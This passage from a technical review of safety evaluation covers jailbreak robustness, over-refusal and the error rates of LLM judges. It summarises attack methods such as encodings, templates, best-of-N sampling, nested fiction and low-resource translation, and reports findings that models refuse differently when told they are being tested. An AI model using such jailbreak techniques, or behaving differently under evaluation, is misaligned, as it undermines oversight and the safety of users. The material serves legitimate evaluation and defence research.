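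Testing only harmful prompts would be most misleading for Mistral-7B. Under the encoding, its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 0.38 to 0.91, which looks like a large gain in safety, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose even more, from 0.01 to 0.63. The harm gap fell from 0.37 to 0.28, a change too small to distinguish from zero with 100 prompts of each kind.

Part of the effect came from the attack's template rather than the altered letters. In a third condition, Zhang and colleagues kept the template but left the request in plain text. The template alone cut Llama's harm gap from 0.83 to 0.16, because its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.10 to 0.83. The template made almost no difference to Qwen, whose harm gap shrank because of the altered letters. Testers who want to know why an attack changes a model's refusals therefore need controls that use the attack's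 template without its other changes.

A model might refuse encoded harmless requests more often because they are harder for it to decode. To check, Zhang and colleagues had four models decode both harmful and harmless requests. For three of the models, the share decoded correctly differed by at most 2 percentage points between the two kinds. The fourth, Tülu, decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones, a difference too small to explain its results.

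A bigger concern is that the judge counted replies as refusals if they only repeated the request or were irrelevant to it. When two other models relabelled a sample of responses, one put 63% of the judge's refusals in those categories and the other put 49%. Leaving out the replies that only repeated the request hardly changed the harm gaps for this encoding. Even so, many of these "refusals" probably came from a confused model, and this report would otherwise call them safe non-refusals.

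### The harm gap during training

Zhang and colleagues could follow the harm gap through Tülu's training because its developers released checkpoints from three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. This was general training for a chat model, but it included safety data and harmless prompts chosen to reduce over-refusal, so it belongs with training that adds safety.

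| Refusal rate or gap | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain, harmless | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain, harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded, harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded, harmless | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded, harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

Between the first and last checkpoints, refusals of encoded harmful prompts fell from 99 to 94 out of 100. Five prompts changed from refusal to non-refusal, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

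The encoded harm gap, however, rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38), because the refusal rate fell by 0.31 on harmless prompts and by only 0.05 on harmful ones. The later model was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and a test with only harmful prompts would not have shown this improvement.

A wider harm gap doesn't necessarily mean greater jailbreak robustness. The later checkpoint's refusals were more selective, but it did not refuse more encoded harmful requests than the earlier one, and the study doesn't show how harmful its other answers were. The improved selectivity matters to a developer who wants robustness without over-refusal, but it doesn't show that the encoding had become a weaker attack.

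The plain-text results also prevent a mistake that Zhang and colleagues made in an earlier analysis, when they measured only encoded prompts. They saw refusals of harmless requests fall at each stage and concluded that training was gradually repairing the damage from the encoding. When they added plain-text prompts, they found that Tülu was refusing fewer harmless requests in every format. The plain-text harm gap had risen by 0.25, almost exactly as much as the encoded one. The encoded gap was 0.35 below the plain-text gap at the start and 0.34 below it at the end, so they withdrew the claim.

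The comparison between models rests on one encoding. The results did not replicate with a second encoding, which used bold mathematical letters. Llama's harm gap was 0.18 instead of 0.00, and Qwen's was 0.77 instead of about 0.6. Mistral could not read the letters. The complete loss of the harm gap is therefore specific to Llama with the first encoding.

All the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Because the models refused nearly all the encoded harmful prompts, the study can't show whether the encoding makes them treat harmful and harmless requests alike or just pushes one refusal rate close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues also chose their thresholds and encoding using the same 200 prompts on which they report results. Even so, one model had a harmful-prompt refusal rate of 0.99 and a harm gap of zero, which is enough to show that the refusal rate on harmful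 prompts isn't a sufficient measure on its own.

### Different wordings of the same request

The average refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't show whether a model's refusals depend on wording. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmless requests in six wordings each, and a model refuses 30 of the 600 prompts, or 5%. It might refuse all six wordings of five requests, which would make it consistently overcautious about a few topics. Or it might refuse only one wording each of 30 requests, which would mean its refusals depend on small changes in phrasing. If its refusals of harmful requests were equally sensitive to phrasing, an attacker could get past many of them by rephrasing.

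Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure this. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two similar benchmarks and paraphrased them to make a set of about 10,000. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones, based on the vectors for their tokens, the probabilities it assigned to those tokens and the perplexity of the whole prompt. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

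Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of the harmless prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with equal refusal rates can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse.

The conclusion is plausible, but the hundredfold difference exaggerates the evidence for it. The two models' average scores were much closer, 0.737 and 0.670, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above the first. A high score also means that a model processed two prompts very differently, which isn't quite the same as contradicting itself. And the closest answered prompt may not be a paraphrase of the refused one, because the search covered every prompt the model had answered. It would be more direct to measure the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refuses some wordings and answers others. A developer could calculate this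 at every checkpoint without access to the model's internal state.

The wording of a prompt can also reveal that it is part of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that they were in a scored safety evaluation. Refusals rose by 13.8 percentage points on harmful prompts and 3.9 on harmless ones, averaged over English and five Indian languages. The evidence is weaker for models that are not told they are being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test of its safety and 34.7% when it mentioned no test. However, this is a correlation on 55 prompts selected because they often triggered such remarks.

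### Fixed and adaptive attacks

To test how checkpoints behave under attack, a tester can prepare a fixed set of attack prompts and replay it on each one. A change in the unsafe rate then can't come from a change in the attacks. Replaying prompts also takes little compute, and other people can repeat the test.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences that screen or alter prompts before a model answers. They ran a fixed set of 100 jailbreak prompts, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open-weight models. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. One defence flags text with high perplexity. It suits attacks like GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish and nearly always have very high perplexity. It flagged none of the fluent prompts in 3,000 trials.

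That filter would have looked excellent on a fixed set of GCG suffixes. The study didn't involve fine-tuning, but the results for R2D2 suggest the same thing can happen when developers train and test a model against the same kind of attack.

Pratap and colleagues argue that attacks from public sources are a fair test for their purpose, because a defence that fails against them can't be claimed to withstand attacks designed to defeat it. A fixed attack can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't rule one out, because its failure shows only that this particular prompt didn't work.

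An adaptive attack keeps searching for a prompt that works. The search can use the model's gradients, another language model, or a person's ingenuity.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. It covers 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

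Three of the 12 defences used fine-tuning to add safety. One, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and reached 100% success against it on HarmBench. Another, MetaSecAlign, protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark, but an adaptive search raised that to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise to new ones. They note that in earlier work on image classifiers, only methods that generated new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

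Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attempted attacks. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automated search.

These figures describe what a determined attacker can eventually achieve rather than how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which defence is stronger.

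An attack that succeeds against every checkpoint 100% of the time can't show whether one has become harder to break than another, even though the effort required may have grown a great deal. Developers can compare checkpoints more informatively by giving the attacker the same limited budget at each one and recording how many queries each success takes.

Adaptive attacks also vary from run to run. An attacker may find a good strategy against one checkpoint and miss it against the next, which would look like an improvement in the model. Repeating the whole search several times at each checkpoint shows how large this effect is. The search rewards any response the judge labels harmful, so it can also find prompts that cause the judge to mislabel harmless responses. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

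Fixed sets have a less obvious bias when testers build them by attacking the first checkpoint. If they keep only the prompts that worked, the attack success rate starts at or near 100%, so almost any change will be a fall. Further training of any kind may stop some of the prompts from working, because the attacker tuned them to weights that have since changed. A developer can estimate how much of the fall is due to this by training a second copy of the model on ordinary data for the same number of steps and replaying the same attacks on it. Attacks made against an unrelated model would avoid the problem, although fewer of them may work.

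The most useful arrangement is to run a fixed set of attack prompts on every checkpoint and adaptive attacks, which need more resources, on only a few checkpoints, including any that might be released. If the unsafe rate falls on the fixed set but stays the same under adaptive attack, the model has learned to resist little beyond those prompts. In both tests, the developer should put matched harmless requests through the same attack templates. Otherwise, a model that refuses anything resembling an attack will get the same score as one that still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

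## Sampling responses and allowing for the judge's errors

To measure an unsafe rate, the tester chooses decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, and decides how many responses to collect per prompt. The tester also chooses a judge to label the responses and a rule for combining the labels into a rate. Each of these choices can change the unsafe rate substantially even when the model stays the same. A developer who changes one of them between checkpoints can't separate its effect from the effect of training.

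### Decoding settings

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same response every time. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

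Sampling temperature changes how often a reply opens with a refusal, even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose that at temperature 1 a reply opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with a compliant phrase 1% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the compliant opening appears about 9% of the time. Lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds, so the compliant opening appears about once in 10,000 replies. Under greedy decoding it never appears.

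Greedy decoding is easy to reproduce, but it misses the unlikely responses that some users will get. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend it only as a control. They ran two of their three models at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They also record the settings that exclude very unlikely tokens or discourage repetition, because these also affect the responses.

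### Repeated attempts

If one attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If K attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Attempts (K) | Probability of at least one success when p = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 400 | 98% |

The attack is no stronger at 400 attempts than at one. It has only had more chances.

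The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Under greedy decoding, an unchanged prompt produces the same response every time, so 400 attempts achieve no more than one. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

The formula also applies to only one prompt at a time, and prompts differ in difficulty. If 100 prompts have an average success probability p of 1%, the number that break within 90 attempts each depends on how p varies among them. If every prompt has p = 0.01, about 60 will break. If ten have p = 0.1 and the rest never work, about 10 will break. If one always works and the rest never do, only 1 will break. A one-attempt rate of 1% is compatible with all three results, and putting the average p into the formula gives the highest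 of them.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread directly. They assume that the success probabilities of the prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. They fit the parameters to the number of successes on each prompt in n attempts, then extrapolate to a larger number N:

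success at N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n attempts) × (n / N)^a

Here a is the shape parameter. The more prompts there are with a success probability close to zero, the smaller a is and the more slowly success rises with further attempts. If an attack breaks 60% of prompts within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%.

Using 100 attempts per prompt, the method predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. However, under a Beta distribution every prompt has a nonzero chance of success, so the forecast always rises towards 100% as attempts increase, even if some prompts would never work. The fit also applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and prompts, so a developer would have to repeat it at each checkpoint.

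Repeated sampling matters even without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five safety-fine-tuned models. They compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1, using StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
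|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. A developer who compared two checkpoints on single greedy responses could miss an equally large difference.

### When two success rates are comparable

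Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must measure those quantities accurately. To define the quantity, a tester must state what counts as success, what population of harmful requests the test prompts represent, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts they get.

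Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failed comparison involves Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the decoding settings and leaves the prompt unchanged. Its developers reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings with eight responses each, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses for the judge. GCG got one response to its final suffix. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

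They then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of the model, with 49 responses at each of the 49 settings. Success on a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others, and a small chance is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

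Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' large comparison, unaltered, 50 times each at temperature 2. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' comparison scored 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, and some of the requests were harmless, so 83% isn't a true unsafe rate. It does show that an attack with 50 attempts needs to beat 50 plain repeats before its success can be credited to its wording.

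Rates can also depend on how the tester combines results from several attacks. Suppose three jailbreak templates succeed on 10, 20 and 30 of the same 100 requests, with no overlap. The average success rate per template is 20%, but at least one template succeeds on 60% of the requests.

| Rule for combining the results | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Average over the templates | 20% |
| Best single template | 30% |
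| Any template succeeds | 60% |

Papers have used the label "Top-1" for both the 30% and the 60%. The 30% may also be too high if the tester chose the best template on the same 100 requests used to score it. Testing the chosen template on new requests removes this bias.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the number of responses per request can reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request. DeepInception, which hides the request inside nested fiction, scored 32% with one response. When both attacks had at most five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

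### Kinds of judge

Phrase matching, or keyword matching, is the cheapest method, but it counts every safe non-refusal as a successful attack.

Safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard and HarmBench's judge, are consistent and need fairly little compute, but their training examples determine what they label harmful, and those labels may not match the tester's policy.

In rubric scoring, a general-purpose language model judges responses against written criteria, as in StrongREJECT. Under StrongREJECT's published instructions, the judge must count a response as a refusal if it gives no specific information that would help with the request. The refusal label therefore covers many safe non-refusals as well as plain refusals, so a tester shouldn't use it to calculate the refusal rate.

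Decomposition breaks the harmful request into smaller questions. JADES, a judge from 2025, gives each question a weight, finds the sentences in the response that address it, scores each answer on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. If three questions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the answers score 1, 0.5 and 0, the total is 0.65. JADES counts a total between 0.25 and 0.75 as a partial success.

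The choice of judging method can decide which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They judged the responses with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's rubric. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the responses back into English.

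| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of eight by keywords and last by the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase but give no help. The classifier scored DeepInception much lower than the rubric did and the translation attack much higher, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient than the rubric.

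Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B Chat the 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One author read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%, which is close to the rubric's result. However, they never checked the Qwen3 judge systematically against human labels, and they ran the experiment only once.

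Mu compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that the differences between them came from their methods. One dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses to five attacks, including refusals. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of these responses, StrongREJECT's rubric on 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3%. JADES flagged 5.8% of the responses that people had labeled as failed attacks (its false positive rate).

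The other dataset, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because it leaves out refusals. People labeled 73 of its 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures for accuracy and F1 (a combined measure of missed successes and false alarms) are enough to work out the counts behind them for three of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of real successes flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 92% (67 of 73) | 3.9% (10 of 257) |
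| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 89% (65 of 73) | 5.8% (15 of 257) |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 75% (55 of 73) | 11.7% (30 of 257) |

JailbreakBench's judge prompts a language model for a single overall verdict. Its accuracy is 85.5%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 78%, because 257 of the 330 responses were failed jailbreaks. False positive rates matter more than accuracy for safety fine-tuning, since most responses from a well-trained model are safe and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

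JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same research, so they may share assumptions about what a successful jailbreak is. JADES also ranked first on JailMeter-Eva, which makes its lead more convincing. Both datasets are in English and use older models, so the error rates may differ on a new checkpoint's responses.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Write α for the true unsafe rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags. Harmful responses make up a share α of the total, so correct flags make up TPR × α. Safe responses make up 1 − α, so false flags make up FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives:

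observed unsafe rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, and safety fine-tuning cuts the true unsafe rate from 20% to 2%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 20% | 2% |
| Correct flags | 18% | 1.8% |
| False flags | 4% | 4.9% |
| Observed unsafe rate | 22% | 6.7% |

The true rate fell by a factor of ten, but the observed rate fell by a factor of only about three. After training, about 73% of flags are false (4.9 of every 6.7). Even a perfectly safe checkpoint would score 5%, so as training gets closer to its goal, the judge's errors account for more of the measured rate.

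Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second checkpoint this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen, whose 1978 paper was about estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. Both papers estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses with human labels.

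The calibration set has to be large when failures are rare. If people label 200 safe responses and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, the estimated FPR is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. With an observed rate of 6.7%, the true unsafe rate could be anything from zero to about 4.6%, before counting the uncertainty in the other numbers. If the observed rate were 4%, the formula would give a negative rate, which means either the estimated FPR is too high for these responses or the sample happened to contain unusually few flagged responses.

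*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses the case where a tester knows only rough limits on the judge's errors. The formula then gives a range for the true rate. If the FPR lies between 4% and 6% and the TPR between 85% and 95%, an observed rate of 6.7% implies a true rate between 0.8% and 3.3%. The tester can conclude that this checkpoint is much safer than one at 20%, but can't rank it against one at 2%.

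False positives also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts. If its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of requests (1 − 0.99^50) as broken after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt fails. With the 10,000 samples that Angell and colleagues used, a judge with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63% of requests.

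Angell and colleagues' results suggest that their judge does better than that, at least on some models. It flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if its errors fall evenly across requests, it can wrongly flag no more than about 2 in 100,000 of that model's responses. It may make more errors on Llama's responses, so some of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could still be false. Reading one flagged response per request would be a practical check, with at most 313 responses to read per model.

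### When training changes the judge's errors

The correction works across checkpoints only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and safety fine-tuning may change them. Suppose training teaches the model to replace short refusals with long, careful answers that discuss the dangerous topic, and the judge's FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.12. A true unsafe rate of 2% would then be measured as 0.90 × 2% + 0.12 × 98%, or about 13.6%. A developer who corrected this with the old FPR would get about 10%, five times the true rate, and might reject a good checkpoint. If the new style instead lowered the FPR, the same correction would make the model look safer than it is.

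A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems and still report different attack success rates for them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The researchers also cite a real case in which the developers of a jailbreak found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

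The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which Fiedler (2026) calls J in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more the division magnifies any mismatch between the error rates used in the correction and the judge's actual ones, so the corrected estimate can be worse than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler shows this with judges that mark answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. One judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

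| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error larger while still giving a statistically significant result. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts with the rate that people found in a labeled sample of the model's own responses, then adjusts it based on how the judge's verdicts on the full set differ from its verdicts on the sample. It was the only method that identified the better model, though it overestimated the difference between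 the two.

The judge marked these answers for correctness, not harm, and was unusually poor at marking Gemma's. Two checkpoints of one model probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen. But safety fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's responses to harmful prompts, and those are the responses the judge has to label. A developer should therefore have people label a fresh sample from at least the first and last checkpoints, including responses the judge didn't flag. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates and J for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

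### Uncertainty from a limited sample

A rate from a finite test is uncertain even with a perfect judge. If 5 of 100 responses to different prompts are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate is about 2% to 11%. With 20 of 400, it narrows to about 3% to 8%.

Several responses to one prompt tell the tester less than the same number of responses to different prompts, because a prompt that works once is likely to work again. If a tester collects m responses per prompt and the results within a prompt have a correlation of r, the sample is worth about:

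number of responses / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 100 prompts, ten responses each and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, the 1,000 responses give about as much precision as 182 independent ones. The bootstrap is a simple way to account for this. It draws prompts at random from the test set many times, keeping all of each prompt's responses, and recalculates the rate each time. When comparing two checkpoints, the tester should draw the same prompts for both so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

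A test with no failures at all still leaves room for many. If the true failure rate is u, the probability of zero failures in n independent trials is (1 − u)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 400 trials, the limit is about 0.75%, so the model could still fail up to about 7,500 times in a million requests from the same distribution. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful responses, the limit rises to about 0.83%. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

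The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. It also assumes independent trials, so 400 responses to one prompt give a bound only for that prompt.

### Estimating and forecasting rare failures

Millions of trials are too expensive to run at every checkpoint, and research in 2025 and 2026 has looked for cheaper ways to estimate rare failures. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They push the model's hidden states towards compliance to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely it was under the original:

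weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's responses is harmful, and 1 in 10 of the unsafe version's. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful responses.

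The method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has, and the judge's errors still affect its estimates. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

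In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They pause at intervals and move the remaining budget to the partly written responses that seem most likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million probability could become six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability that a tester can estimate from a modest sample.

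These methods estimate how often a known prompt or distribution of prompts leads to harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast the highest probability of harm that any prompt will reach in a set much larger than the one they tested. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. With 1,000 test prompts, these ten cover fractions from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and extending the line gives a forecast for 1 in 100,000.

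When Jones and colleagues forecast the misuse risk for 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a release look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging full responses. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled responses and checked them for a keyword. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. None of the experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come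 from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts can fail when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. It proposes another form of fine-tuning to make a model's worst failures predictable. The training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small group and a large one, and measures how badly the highest risk scores in the small group forecast those in the large one. The language-model experiments use a harmless stand-in for jailbreaking, in which the model must keep a password secret.

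## Following both rates across training checkpoints

A developer should log four things before training and at every checkpoint: the refusal rate on harmful prompts, the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts, the unsafe rate, and some measure of whether the model can still do useful work. Leaving one out can hide what changed. For example, the Tülu checkpoints became much more selective in what they refused, while their refusal rate on harmful prompts hardly changed.

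A series of checkpoints can also show whether the two rates change too late to be useful. For example, a model might start to weaken at step 100 but still pass its tests until step 300.

### What it means for a rate to lag

A rate lags if another measure crosses its warning level at an earlier checkpoint than the rate does. The other measure could be the success rate of an adaptive attack or a number computed from hidden states.

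lag = first checkpoint at which the rate crosses its level − first checkpoint at which the other measure crosses its level

If the refusal rate passes its threshold at step 200 and the unsafe rate passes 10% at step 300, the unsafe rate lags the refusal rate by 100 steps.

A developer can make almost any measure cross its alarm level first by making that level strict enough. For a fair test, the developer fixes the levels for both rates before the run starts and sets them so that each would raise equally many false alarms on runs that stay safe.

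Noise can produce an apparent lead too. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate stays at 5% throughout training, and a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 100 independent prompts each, with an alarm level of 10%. Each checkpoint has a 2.8% chance of reaching that level, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 44%. A noisy measure will often reach its alarm level before a precise one does, even though it gives no earlier warning of a real change. Requiring two checkpoints in a row at or above the level cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1.5%.

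The spacing of the checkpoints limits how short a lag between the two rates anyone can detect. If both rates cross their thresholds between the checkpoints at steps 100 and 250, either one could have crossed first by almost 150 steps.

### Adversarial training, checkpoint by checkpoint

Lan and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B with R2D2, the adversarial safety method that keeps updating its own pool of attacks, and another with ordinary instruction tuning on UltraChat, a large set of harmless conversations. Only the R2D2 run was meant to add safety. Both runs lasted 500 steps and used the same random seed and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. They chose the earliest checkpoint that refused stably as each run's reference, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for instruction tuning.

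A fixed set of GCG attacks was generated from one source checkpoint and replayed on all the others. Over-refusal was measured with the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Checkpoint | R2D2: attack success | R2D2: XSTest refusal | Instruction tuning: attack success | Instruction tuning: XSTest refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.284 |
| Step 50 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 0.064 |
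| Step 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.570 | 0.080 |
| Step 250 | 0.035 | 0.664 | 0.588 | 0.076 |
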